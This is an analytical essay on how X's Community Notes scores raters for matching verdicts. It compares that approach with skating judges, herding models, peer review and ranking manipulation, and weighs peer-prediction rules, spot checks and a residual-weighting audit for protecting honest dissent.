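The International Skating Union (ISU) uses software to flag scores that fall outside a "corridor" around the average of the other judges' scores. Observers review the flagged scores, and a judge can receive a letter of criticism, a formal assessment or, after repeated assessments, a suspension. Before the 2018 Winter Olympics, BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* rebuilt the software from public documents and found that it would flag barely 1% of scores for technical elements and even fewer for artistic components. A former ISU official said judges knew "how to play within that band".

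Across more than 1,600 figure skating performances, judges gave skaters from their own country an average of 3.4 points more than the other judges did. Of more than 200 judges, 27 did this so consistently that the odds of it being chance were below 1 in 100,000. The ISU's software missed this because it checked one performance at a time.

A narrower corridor would catch more favouritism, but it would also flag many more honest scores. Suppose an honest judge's score typically differs from the panel average by 2 points, in either direction, and the corridor flags 1% of honest scores. If a judge adds 2 points for every compatriot, the corridor will flag only about 6% of those scores. To catch half of them, the ISU would have to flag 29% of honest scores too. Favouritism is much easier to detect in a judge's record over time. Across 25 compatriots, the average excess would still be about 2 points,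 while chance alone would typically produce an average of only 0.4.

Even a long record can mislead if the panel is corrupt. One judge told BuzzFeed News that five or six members of a panel sometimes agree in advance on how to mark a team, so that an honest colleague "can look like they're biased when in fact they are not". The same problem appeared in the simulated attacks on X's filter once there were enough saboteurs to decide the outcome.

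Anonymity didn't end favouritism either. The economist Eric Zitzewitz couldn't tell which judge gave which score, but he could compare skaters who had a compatriot on the panel with skaters who didn't. The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the reform. The ISU went back to naming judges in the 2016–17 season.

### Trimming the extreme scores

The system also limits what a judge can gain by exaggerating. For each aspect of a performance, the ISU drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight judges give a skater 7.6, 7.7, 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.5, and a ninth thinks the skater deserves 8.0 but wants them to win.

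| Ninth judge's score | Plain average | Average without highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 7.98 | 7.96 |
| 8.5 | 8.03 | 8.03 |
| 10.0 | 8.20 | 8.03 |

With trimming, the judge gains nothing by scoring above 8.5. But a small exaggeration has slightly more effect than it would in a plain average, because the judge's score is one of seven that count instead of one of nine.

Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) compared 29,383 evaluations from panels with and without trimming. Experts gave compatriots significantly higher scores on panels without trimming, but this favouritism was generally insignificant on panels that used it. Figure skating seems to be an exception, since the home advantage of 3.4 points arose under trimming. One likely reason is that a skating score is the sum of many marks, so a judge can raise each one slightly without giving the panel's highest mark for any of them.

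Another reason could be who picks the judges. In figure skating, national federations have traditionally chosen them, and biased judges have been more likely to reach the Olympics. In ski jumping, where a central body chooses, biased judges have been less likely to. The way skating selects judges may be about to change, because in July 2026 the ISU (2026) appointed a Head of Officials for the sport, who will lead the evaluation of judges and their appointment to ISU events.

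The argument over dissenting judges continues. At the 2026 Winter Olympics, a French judge put the French ice dancers nearly eight points ahead of the Americans in the free dance, and the French couple won by 1.43 points overall. According to Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026), the International Skating Union (ISU) replied that "a range of scores" is normal on any panel. The ISU has to accept a range if it wants honest opinions, but doing so also protects a judge who is helping a compatriot.

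The ISU has started to look for other standards. Reuters' *Olympics-Figure Skating turns to AI to tackle judging controversies* (2026) describes tests of cameras that measure the height and rotation of jumps. It also reports that the ISU has analysed more than 750,000 marks for technical elements to check how consistent judges are across events. Camera measurements could provide a standard for part of the score that doesn't depend on the panel. Scores for artistry will still depend on judges' opinions, much as a note's helpfulness depends on raters' opinions.

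Skating judges are the closest parallel to Community Notes raters, because both are compared with their colleagues when there is no correct answer to check against. But a judge's federation may reward loyalty, which pulls some scores away from the panel average. A judge on a panel of nine also has far more influence over that average than most raters have over a note's verdict.

### Telling the boss what the boss already thinks

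An employee whose pay depends on a superior's judgement has only one person's opinion to match. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that giving employees an incentive to work can make them less honest, even when the boss wants the truth and they have no wish to flatter.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A boss wants to know some number, such as what a project will cost. An employee can research it, and harder work gives a more accurate estimate. The boss also has a rough estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward effort only by how closely the employee's estimate matches the boss's own.

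This works well if the employee doesn't know what the boss thinks. Their best guess of the boss's estimate is then their best guess of the cost, so they work hard and report honestly. But suppose the employee's research gives a cost of £10 million, and they hear a remark in the corridor suggesting that the boss's estimate is £13 million. The research is typically off by £1 million, the boss's estimate is typically off by £2 million, and the remark typically misrepresents the boss's estimate by £1 million. All the errors are independent, and the employee knew nothing else about the cost beforehand.

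As evidence of the true cost, the remark has an error variance of 2² + 1² = 5, compared with 1 for the research. An honest estimate therefore gives the research five-sixths of the weight:

(5/6) × 10 + (1/6) × 13 = 10.5

As evidence of what the boss thinks, the research has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and the remark only 1. If pay falls with the squared gap from the boss's estimate, the best report reverses the weights:

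(1/6) × 10 + (5/6) × 13 = 12.5

The employee did the research and then mostly reported the boss's opinion. The boss sees that their two estimates are close and may feel reassured, although the employee's estimate largely repeats the boss's own.

Stronger rewards for agreement induce more effort but also give the employee more reason to slant the report. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty. In the model, the wish to conform also makes decisions more centralised, presumably because employees' reports are worth less.

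X has to make a similar choice, since a weaker audit might make ratings more honest but also more careless. The hint about the boss's opinion corresponds to anything that lets a rater guess the verdict, such as a link to official statistics. But the boss in the model forms an opinion before the employee reports. On Community Notes, the ratings determine the verdict, so a slanted rating also affects the standard X uses to judge other raters.

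### Forecasters with a reputation to protect

Forecasters and investors eventually find out what happened, but this may not be enough to protect those who correctly disagree with the crowd. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care whether the labour market thinks they are able may copy other managers' investments and ignore valuable information of their own.

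*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) explains that the crucial assumption is that able people observe parts of the same truth, while the others observe unrelated noise. Two able managers therefore tend to agree, even when something nobody could have predicted makes them both wrong. An observer who sees two managers agree has some reason to think that both are able.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose half of managers are able. Able managers all see the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and the rest are guessing. Good and bad investments are equally common. If observers take each manager's decision as an honest opinion, this is the chance they will give that a manager is able:

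| | Manager was right | Manager was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the other manager | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the other manager | 53% | 13% |

A manager who is wrong in company loses little, while one who is wrong alone is nearly ruined. Being right alone is also worth less than being right together. Now take a second manager who has seen the first one invest but whose own signal is against it. The two signals are equally good, so each is right with a chance of 50%. Following their own signal gives the second manager an average reputation of 33%, and copying gives 56%. They copy, and the market never hears about the second signal. (Observers who realise this will learn nothing about the second manager from the decision, but by then the information has gone.)

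Shared blame makes herding stronger, but people can herd without it. If able managers made independent mistakes, observers would judge managers only on whether they were right. A third manager who had watched two others invest might still ignore a contrary signal, because the first two are more likely to be right.

In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, experts with a high reputation herd less, partly because they trust their own signals more and partly because they can survive a bad outcome. A long record of matches gives a Community Notes rater similar protection, which a newcomer lacks.

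The same table for raters would have one column fewer, because X counts a rating as right only if it matches the verdict. A rater therefore can't be right alone. A statistician who spots an error that everyone else missed gets the same mark as someone who didn't read the note. An investment manager who was right alone could at least hope for the 53%.

### When it pays to be different

Forecasting contests push people the other way. Suppose 100 people enter a contest to predict which of two teams will win, and everyone who gets it right shares £1,000. You think the favourite has a 70% chance. Of the other 99 entrants, 90 have picked the favourite and nine have picked the underdog. If you pick the favourite too, you can expect

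0.7 × £1,000 / 91 = £7.69

and if you pick the underdog,

0.3 × £1,000 / 10 = £30

You should pick the underdog, even though you expect it to lose.

The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed contests in which people forecast a number and the closest forecast wins. Someone whose private information points slightly above the common view has a reason to forecast a higher number than they believe, because fewer rivals will be there to share the win. The forecasts therefore spread out too much and exaggerate the experts' disagreement. Outlier aversion has the opposite effect among skating judges, whose scores understate their disagreement.

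In contests, unlike in consensus-based auditing, the outcome comes from outside the group and only the best entries win. Contests still offer platforms a useful warning. A platform that replaced its reward for agreement with a large prize for dissenting alone would probably get plenty of dissent, but it could not assume that the dissenters believed what they reported.

### Competitors who judge each other

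When the entrants in a contest also choose the winner, they can improve their own chances by misreporting what they think of their rivals. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys the research on such arrangements, which are used to decide course grades, research awards and loans, among other things. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal can each nominate any colleagues they think deserve a prize. Ann nominates Ben and Cal, Ben nominates Cal, and Cal thinks Ann and Ben both deserve it. If Cal nominates them both, Ben and Cal tie with two nominations each, and a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of winning. If Cal dishonestly leaves out Ben, Cal is certain to win.

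People take such opportunities. Olckers and Walsh cite a study of employees who lowered their co-workers' grades when competing for promotion, and another of entrepreneurs who favoured friends and family when their reports affected who would get a loan. In laboratory experiments, people sabotaged rivals at tasks such as making art and labelling envelopes. The entrepreneurs' behaviour is closer to that of a partisan rater who wants a note to pass for the sake of their side, and doesn't fit models in which people care only about winning for themselves.

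Rewarding agreement can discourage reviewers from marking down their rivals. Under a scheme that Merrifield and Saari proposed in 2009, applicants for telescope time rank a few of each other's applications, and those whose rankings match the consensus move up the list. An astronomer who marks down a strong rival will disagree with the other reviewers and so lose some of the advantage gained. But the scheme also disadvantages an astronomer who sees merit in an odd proposal that most reviewers dismiss. Olckers and Walsh warn that reviewers who expect the consensus to be biased may bias their own reports to match it.

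An organiser can instead ensure that nobody's report affects their own chances. One method is to split the competitors into two groups, have each group pick a winner from the other, and toss a coin between the two winners. Cal then has no incentive to hide Ben's merits or to report them. The coin toss may also eliminate someone whom everybody else would have chosen. Holzman and Moulin proved in 2013 that when each person nominates one other and there must be exactly one winner, any rule that stops people from influencing their own chances must sometimes either deny the prize to someone whom everyone else nominated or give it to someone whom nobody nominated.

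Individuals can influence the verdict in both peer review and Community Notes, but most Community Notes raters are not competing with the person whose work they judge. Any number of notes can become Helpful, so a writer seldom needs another writer's note to fail. Reviewers in the telescope scheme and raters on X are both tempted to match the verdict, but the astronomers are much more tempted to mark down a rival.

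### Changing the numbers

Universities supply many of the numbers used to rank them. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools reacted to the annual ranking by *U.S. News & World Report*, largely by interviewing people who worked at the schools. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores, because those scores counted in the ranking. Some admitted weaker applicants to part-time programmes, whose students *U.S. News* didn't count at the time. Some gave their unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the employment rate.

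A law school can raise its median score without reporting anything false by moving its lowest scorers to a part-time programme whose scores don't count. Suppose it admits 200 students whose scores are spread evenly from 150 to 170, so the median is 160. If it moves the 30 lowest scorers to the part-time programme, the scores that count run from 153 to 170 and the median rises to 161.5, even though the school has the same 200 students.

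Espeland and Sauder also found that school rankings could reinforce themselves. Part of a school's rank came from a survey that asked academics and lawyers about the reputation of many schools, most of which they could hardly know well. An easy way to answer was to remember last year's ranking. A school that slipped for a trivial reason could then lose reputation because it had slipped, and next year's survey would seem to confirm the fall.

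Other institutions have supplied wrong figures. In 2021 *U.S. News* ranked Columbia University joint second among American national universities. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician there, used its public class directory to estimate that the share was between 63% and 67%. In September 2022 Columbia admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods, and gave a new figure of 57%. *U.S. News* ranked it 18th that month.

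The reputation survey resembles consensus-based auditing quite closely, because each respondent's answer helps create the opinion that later respondents will follow. The reported class sizes don't resemble it at all, because one determined professor with a public directory could show that Columbia's figure was wrong, whereas nobody can look up what a rater privately thought of a note.

### Reviews that can hit back

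People who review each other can also change the data by influencing what the other person writes. Guests and hosts review each other on Airbnb, and until 2014 each review appeared as soon as its author submitted it. A guest who complained first risked a bad review in return, which might put off future hosts, so it was safer to be kind or say nothing.

Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz studied an experiment in which Airbnb changed only when reviews were revealed. For some stays, it hid both reviews until the guest and host had each submitted one or the time to write them had run out, so neither could answer a bad review with another. People wrote more reviews, partly because they had to submit their own to see what the other had written. They retaliated less and exchanged fewer compliments, and average ratings fell.

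This is strong evidence that some of the earlier praise was strategic, because the new rule was assigned to stays at random and the stays were otherwise alike. But lower ratings didn't noticeably help guests avoid poor listings, so more honest reports don't automatically lead to better decisions.

Hiding reviews worked on Airbnb because people can't retaliate against a review they haven't read. It would do less for Community Notes, where raters can guess, without seeing other ratings, that a note with an official link will pass. The penalty also comes from X's scoring rule rather than from a host, and it applies no matter how late the other ratings appear.

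## Which audits could protect honest disagreement?

X can change how much raters gain by correctly guessing the verdict, though it can't stop them from guessing. Most of the alternatives are peer prediction rules, which score people against each other but are designed to make honesty the highest-scoring strategy. Others use a trusted answer, reward something other than agreement, or drop the reward.

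### Treating a report as a forecast

In the product example from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, a buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for matching the next buyer's report encourages the first buyer to lie. Their solution is to use each report to forecast another buyer's report, and to score the forecast. A buyer who had a bad experience should put the chance that another buyer also had one at 46%, and a buyer who had a good experience should put it at 29%. The website's operator knows both numbers, so the website forecasts 46% on behalf of anyone who reports a bad experience and 29% on behalf of anyone who reports a good one. It then compares the forecast with one other buyer's report and charges the first buyer the squared error.

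A buyer who had a bad experience believes the 46% forecast, so reporting honestly gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.249. Claiming a good experience would raise the expected penalty to 0.280. Kamar and Horvitz's consensus prediction rule uses the same approach with a forecast of the group's answer.

The difference of 0.03 is small, so if a seller offers the buyer £1 for a good review, the website would have to charge more than £32 per point to make honesty worthwhile.

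A more serious problem is that the website's forecasts assume everyone reasons from the same probabilities. With the same figures applied to notes, a rating of Helpful produces a forecast that the next rater has a 71% chance of approving, and a rating of Not Helpful produces a forecast of 54%. A statistician who has found an error in a note might expect 95% of raters to miss it and approve the note. The 71% forecast is closer to that expectation, so the statistician's expected penalty is 0.22 for an honest rating of Not Helpful and 0.10 for a dishonest rating of Helpful. The rule therefore protects people whose doubts lead them to expect more doubt from others, but not people who know they are nearly alone in their doubts.

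### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed asking people two questions: what they think, and what share of other people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if it is a minority answer. Suppose 30% of raters call a note unhelpful, when raters had predicted 15% on average. (Prelec uses a geometric average.) Each of them earns

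ln(0.30 / 0.15) ≈ 0.69

while those who called it helpful, a response that 70% gave and raters had predicted at 85%, earn ln(0.70 / 0.85) ≈ −0.19. Everyone also earns points for predicting the shares accurately.

Honest answers earn more because people tend to think their own experience is more common than others think it is. Buyers with a bad experience predict that 46% of buyers had one, while buyers with a good experience predict 29%. The average prediction will fall between the two, so a buyer with a bad experience expects "bad" to be a more common answer than the average prediction suggests. With these numbers, that buyer can expect to earn 0.15 by answering honestly and to lose 0.19 by lying.

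This rule can protect the statistician. If 5% of raters spot the error and the others predicted that only 2% would object, "unhelpful" is surprisingly common and scores 0.92. But if the others predicted that 10% would object out of partisanship, the same answer scores -0.69. For the rule to protect an honest answer, the statistician has to believe that others underestimate the number of dissenters.

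Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that the guarantee also requires a very large number of people to judge each item. On Community Notes, a note can get a verdict after about ten ratings. A later version works with small groups, but everyone can earn the maximum by always giving the same answer. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) add in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that predictions are awkward to collect and that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities. X would also be asking every Community Notes rater to think about what the others will say, a habit it has good reason to discourage.

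### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, raters report only their own judgements. The rule gives two raters a point if they agree on a note they have both rated, then subtracts the rate at which they would agree by chance. It estimates that rate by comparing one rater's ratings with the other's ratings of different notes.

Suppose honest raters call 70% of notes helpful and agree with each other on 80% of notes. Two people who each said "helpful" 70% of the time at random would agree on

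0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

of notes, so honest raters score 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22 on average. People who always say "helpful" agree every time, but their ratings of different notes also agree every time, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. One lazy rater among honest ones does no better. That person matches the others on 70% of notes, and chance alone would also produce 70%.

The subtraction also fixes the case in which 80% of notes are good, raters are 75% accurate, and rewarding plain agreement encourages them to approve everything. A rater who thinks a note is poor has a 46% chance of matching an honest peer by saying so. Since 35% of all honest ratings are "poor", the rater scores 0.46 − 0.35 = 0.11 on average. Saying "good" has a 54% chance of a match, but 65% of honest ratings are "good", so the rater would average 0.54 − 0.65 = −0.11.

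Dasgupta and Ghosh were mainly worried about effort, because raters can always say "helpful" without taking the time to read a note carefully. They prove that raters earn at least as much in the equilibrium where everyone makes a full effort and reports honestly as in any other, even if some raters are more skilled than others.

Besides chance agreement, X should worry about agreement between partisans. Suppose that half of all notes favour each political side, and that partisans approve the notes that favour their own. Two partisans from the same side agree every time, while chance would produce agreement half the time, so they score 0.5, more than twice the honest raters' score. Two partisans from opposite sides score −0.5. If X paired raters at random and 60% of them came from one side, partisans in the majority would average +0.1 and partisans in the minority −0.1. X could remove this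 advantage by comparing each rater only with people from the other side, in keeping with its bridging algorithm.

### When there are more than two answers

Community Notes offers three ratings, so the rule has to specify which pairs of ratings count as agreement. Suppose honest raters say Helpful half the time and each of the other two ratings a quarter of the time. Two of them give the same rating on 56% of notes. On another 28%, one says Helpful and the other Somewhat Helpful.

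If only identical ratings count as agreement, honest raters agree on 56% of notes and chance produces 37.5% agreement, so they score 0.56 − 0.375 = 0.185. If they say Helpful whenever they mean Somewhat Helpful, they agree on 84% of notes and chance produces 62.5%, so their score rises to 0.215.

Shnayder and colleagues' solution, Correlated Agreement, gives a point for any pair of ratings that occurs more often than expected by chance. Helpful and Somewhat Helpful would occur together on 25% of notes by chance but actually do so on 28%, so this pair now counts as a match.

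| How raters use the three ratings | Score if only identical ratings count | Score under Correlated Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 0.185 | 0.215 |
| Helpful in place of Somewhat Helpful | 0.215 | 0.215 |

Dropping the middle rating no longer increases or reduces a rater's reward. Shnayder and colleagues prove that under their rule no strategy does better than honesty and ignoring the item altogether always does worse, but they don't prove that every other dishonest strategy does worse.

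The problem seems to be common. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other. Counting only identical answers is safe when one student's grade makes each of the other possible grades less likely to come from a second student. About a third of the questions with three possible grades met this condition, and none of the questions with more possible grades did.

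Raters' impressions are also more fine-grained than any short list of answers. Under plain agreement, the threshold for a "high" grade can drift until everyone gives the same grade. Frongillo and colleagues show that subtracting chance agreement prevents this, but the threshold then moves to a fixed point that the teacher doesn't choose. In their bell-curve example, a grader's best cutoff is about 27% of the one other graders use. If a teacher announces a demanding cutoff of 1.0, which 24% of essays would pass, each grader's best cutoff is 0.27, which 42% would pass. If everyone adopts that, the best cutoff falls to 0.07, which 48% would pass, and it continues toward the point at which half the essays pass. The small-group version of the truth serum leads to the same point.

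Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for more detail than the teacher needs, such as "low", "medium" or "high". They would score those reports with Correlated Agreement, then sort the essays into pass and fail. This allows a wider choice of stable cutoffs. Community Notes already asks raters to choose from three options, so X could try something similar.

All these rules also assume that people care about their score and not the outcome. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude from their analysis a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more business. On Community Notes, that would exclude everyone who wants a note to pass or fail for political reasons.

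### Checking some answers independently

Subtracting chance agreement doesn't stop raters from coordinating on a superficial cue, such as a link to official statistics. If 70% of notes have such a link and everyone approves exactly those notes, they score 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.22 for honest raters.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this weakness is unavoidable for any rule that uses only people's reports and has no prior knowledge of how their impressions are distributed. Such a rule cannot distinguish agreement about an essay's quality from agreement about its length. The organiser needs some information from outside the group to ensure that honesty always earns the highest reward.

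One recommended audit is the spot check, which compares a random sample of reports with an independent answer. In a large class, for example, a teaching assistant could regrade some of the peer-graded essays. Students whose grades are checked earn more for agreeing with the assistant, and everyone else gets a flat reward, so agreeing with other students earns nothing.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that replacing the flat reward with peer prediction, to give people a reason to be honest in unchecked reports too, makes things worse. Suppose a rater would give up 1 point to avoid the effort of reading carefully, and a careful rating earns 10 points more than a lazy one if X checks it. If unchecked ratings earn a flat reward, the rater is better off reading carefully as long as X checks more than 10% of ratings, whatever other raters do.

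Now suppose X also rewards agreement on unchecked ratings, and everyone else approves notes with official links. A rater who switches to careful reading will disagree with them more often, at a cost of, say, 2 points per unchecked rating. If X checks a share p of ratings, switching pays only if

10p > 1 + 2(1 − p)

so X has to check more than 25%. X could aim lower and try only to make honesty pay better when everyone is honest. But honest raters still agree with each other less than people who all follow the same link rule. If this costs them 1 point per unchecked rating, X has to check more than 18%. The reward for agreement has given raters a reason to stay with the group, and X needs extra checks to overcome it.

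Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that their result covers every peer-prediction rule they knew of that needs no prior knowledge of people's impressions, provided that everyone can see the same uninformative cue without effort. Peer prediction looks much better if no such cue exists. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if each item has even a small chance of being rated by a trusted, honest rater, honesty is essentially the only equilibrium under their rule, but they assume that people have nothing else to coordinate on. People who rate notes on X can see links, party names and the author's spelling, so it is more realistic to assume that they share a cue.

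The main objection to spot checks is that they take too many resources. Dasgupta and Ghosh call random checking very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate people. But the scale may be manageable for Community Notes, because one trusted verdict on a note can be used to check everyone who rated it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a system of this kind was effective over three years in a large university class. Luca de Alfaro and others have proposed extending the checks to more students by arranging students in layers. Staff check the top layer, whose grades are then used to check the students below them.

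### Who supplies the answer?

A spot check by an expert reverses the statistician's incentive. The statistician expects only 5% of raters to notice the error but is 90% sure that an expert would. If a match gains a point and a mismatch loses one, an honest rating scores −0.9 on average when X compares it with another rater's and +0.8 when X compares it with the expert's. No peer-prediction rule protects a rater that well when they are right but almost no one else agrees.

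Checking raters against experts works only if X can find experts it can trust. An expert can say whether a note quotes the unemployment rate correctly. But whether the note is helpful may depend on whether readers needed to know the rate, and experts can disagree about that for the same political reasons as everyone else. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown assume that trusted evaluators may make random mistakes but are not biased. If X's experts all had the same political leaning, raters would learn to predict the experts instead of the crowd.

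X could limit the checks to narrower questions, such as whether the source supports the claim and whether the quotation is complete. People from both political sides could answer these independently, and X could drop any note they disagree on. This would give honest raters a fair test on facts, but it would leave the most disputed notes unchecked, so a partisan could pass every test and still vote by party on the rest. Raters must also not be able to tell which notes X will check, or they could read only those carefully, as reviewers could on Stack Exchange's sites.

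Another source of answers would be a random panel of ordinary users whose own ratings never affect their standing. They would have no reason to conform, so their verdict would reflect the majority's honest opinion. But the panel would still rule against the statistician, whose view is in the minority.

### What people do under these rules

There are far more proofs about peer prediction than experiments, and the experimental results conflict. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao and colleagues paid some online workers by peer prediction and others a flat fee, and those paid the flat fee were honest more often. Peer prediction gave workers who would otherwise have told the truth a reason to look for a more profitable strategy.

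This is worrying for any platform whose volunteers are mostly honest, but the task made honesty unusually easy. Players only had to report a signal they had been given, whereas checking a note takes work, and a flat reward gives nobody a reason to do it. The experimenters also didn't explain that everyone could do well by being honest.

*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014), by Boi Faltings and others, reports better results from experiments with the peer truth serum, a rule that pays more for agreement on rare answers. In its simplest form, the payment for a match is 1 divided by the share of people who give that answer. If the buyer with the bad experience admits it, she has a 46% chance of a match. Since 35% of buyers report bad experiences, she earns 0.46/0.35, or about 1.3, on average. If she claims a good experience, she earns 0.54/0.65, or about 0.8. In the experiments,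 the bonus corrected biases that workers shared and raised the accuracy of their answers by up to 80%.

Shnayder and colleagues point out that Faltings's task had many possible answers, which made it harder for workers to settle on the same uninformative one. Community Notes offers raters only three answers, so in this respect at least it is closer to the task in *Trick or Treat*.

The broadest comparison is by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, who hired people in an online labour market to analyse the content of a website. They tried more than a dozen ways of motivating them. According to Horton and Shaw, in *Epistemic Crowdsourcing*, a set of slides about the project, the schemes included:

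- rewards for accuracy or for agreement
- penalties for inaccuracy or for disagreement
- bets on one's own accuracy
- a promise of future work
- a personal appeal with a photograph
- payment regardless of performance
- the Bayesian truth serum

Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes the researchers as finding "two clear front-runners", the truth serum and the penalty for disagreement. The social and psychological appeals had no measurable effect.

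That the penalty for disagreement worked is evidence for X's approach. It probably worked because the questions had correct answers that most attentive people would find, so the best way to match other workers was to do the task properly. The same should be true of a note that misquotes a number in an easily checked source. But the experiment measured whether answers were accurate, not whether workers reported what they thought, and the two can differ when the popular answer is wrong. Few of the workers can have worked out the truth serum's formula, so it may have helped simply because it made them think about the question from another person's point of view.

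### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a different kind of audit for Community Notes, which doesn't reward agreement with the verdict. It starts by fitting X's usual model to the ratings. For each rating, it then calculates the residual, the difference between the rating a person gave and the one the model predicted for them:

e = r − μ − h_u − i_n − f_u g_n

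A rater's variance, σ_u², is the average of their squared residuals. The audit weights each rater by 1/σ_u² and refits the model. A rater whose residuals are typically 0.1 gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, and one whose residuals are typically 0.3 gets 1/0.09 ≈ 11, so the first counts nine times as much.

If residuals are random errors, giving the more reliable rater nine times the weight of the other is the best way to combine their ratings. The result typically misses by 0.095. A plain average would typically miss by 0.16, which is worse than ignoring the less reliable rater altogether.

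The audit should also help people who consistently vote with a political minority. The model has learned to predict their ratings, so their residuals can be small even if they oppose the verdict on many notes. X's existing filter reduces their influence whenever they oppose a verdict that has support from both sides.

Alimohammadi and colleagues tested the method on about a year of ratings up to June 2024, using each week's fit to predict the next week's ratings. Its mean absolute error was 5.73% lower than the unweighted model's, and its median absolute error was 27.99% lower. The larger drop in the median suggests that the method mostly improved predictions that were already good. For example, suppose 60% of ratings have an error of 0.10 and the rest have an error of 0.50. If the small errors shrink by 28% and the large ones stay the same, the median falls by 28% but the mean falls by only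 6.5%.

The baseline in the comparison, as described in the paper, also lacked the rater helpfulness filter, which is the audit that the method is meant to replace. Both versions used all raters with at least ten ratings and all notes with at least five. The result therefore shows that weighting raters predicts ratings better than treating them equally, but it doesn't show that the method beats X's current system.

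### Does predictability deserve a reward?

The residual audit can't distinguish people who are predictable because they are careful from those who always vote with their party or follow the crowd. Someone who judges each note on its merits and sometimes opposes their own side is harder to predict than a loyal partisan. If that person's typical residual is 0.3 and the partisan's is 0.1, the partisan gets nine times the weight.

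It can also punish exactly the dissent that X most needs. Imagine that the statistician has rated 20 notes. On 19 of them the residual was 0.1, but on the note with the hidden error the model predicted 0.9 and the statistician gave 0. The variance is then

(19 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 20 = 0.05

and the statistician's weight falls from 100 to 20. One surprising judgement has cost four-fifths of their influence, although it may have been the most useful rating they ever gave. The audit protects people who disagree in the way the model expects, so it offers much more to a political minority than to someone who has noticed something new.

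Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their estimate of a note's helpfulness converges to the true value, with the least possible variance among weighted versions of the model. But the proof assumes that everyone reports honestly. They call the effect on raters' incentives "a separate behavioral question", and their own model of conformity gives reason to worry about that effect.

In the earlier example from that model, a rater who gave their own opinion a weight of 0.6 had an unpredictable variance of 0.039, compared with 0.090 for an honest rater. The audit would therefore give the conformist 2.3 times the honest rater's weight. If half of raters conform in this way, 20% of any error in their shared forecast ends up in the average rating when X weights everyone equally, and 28% does under the audit's weights. The audit removes the direct reward for matching the verdict but may give more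 influence to people who still try to match it.

A rater could exploit the audit by giving the ratings that the model predicts for them. X publishes its code and data, so a bot could calculate those predictions and rate only notes where they are very close to 0, 0.5 or 1. The version that Alimohammadi and colleagues tested treats any variance below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which caps the weight at 10,000. A bot whose residuals never exceeded 0.01 would reach that cap and count as much as 900 honest raters with typical residuals of 0.3. It could then use that weight against a note it wanted to suppress. If it had a record of 1,000 ratings and missed its predicted rating by 0.9 on that note, its weight would fall only to about 1,100, still equal to roughly 100 of those raters.

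X could prevent the worst of this by setting a much lower cap and counting only ratings made before other people's ratings became public. It would be harder to fix the assumption that predicting ratings better means judging notes better. If every rater started approving notes with official links and rejecting the rest, prediction error would fall sharply, but X would learn less about the notes from the ratings.

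### Removing, hiding or delaying the reward

X could also keep its scoring algorithm but stop rewarding raters for matching verdicts. New contributors could earn permission to write by rating a certain number of notes, much as Meta starts counting people's ratings after their first ten. They would still get some practice, and creating a useful fake account would still take time. They would have no reason to predict the verdict, but X couldn't tell a careful newcomer from one who clicked at random.

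Removing the rater helpfulness filter as well would be riskier, because the filter caught most saboteurs in Truong and colleagues' simulations when there were few of them. X could lower the cutoff instead. Suppose an honest but independent-minded rater matches 60% of verdicts, a careless one matches 50% by guessing, and each has 100 valid ratings.

| Cutoff | Independent-minded raters who pass | Guessers who pass |
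|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 0.55 | 87% | 18% |

The lower cutoff would let in many more honest dissenters for each extra guesser, unless guessers far outnumbered them. It would also make dissent less risky for people who now sit just above 0.66. The change looks worthwhile because guessers add mostly random noise, which averages out over many ratings, while the bias from conformity does not. X would need to look for organised saboteurs separately.

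Hiding the scores is easier but achieves less. People who like to see a number go up might stop chasing it, but as long as the rule stays public, anyone who understands it still has a reason to match the verdict. X's public data and code would also let determined raters work out their own scores. Those who couldn't might become more cautious, because they wouldn't know whether they were far enough above the cutoff to dissent safely. The honest raters among them would also never find out if X had stopped counting their ratings.

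Delayed feedback would mainly slow learning. The 37 rounds of threshold drift in the essay-grading example would take about five weeks with daily results and three years with monthly ones. But X can't hide which notes passed, because it displays them publicly under posts, and experienced raters already know what usually passes. The delay would also keep newcomers from learning quickly about their honest mistakes.
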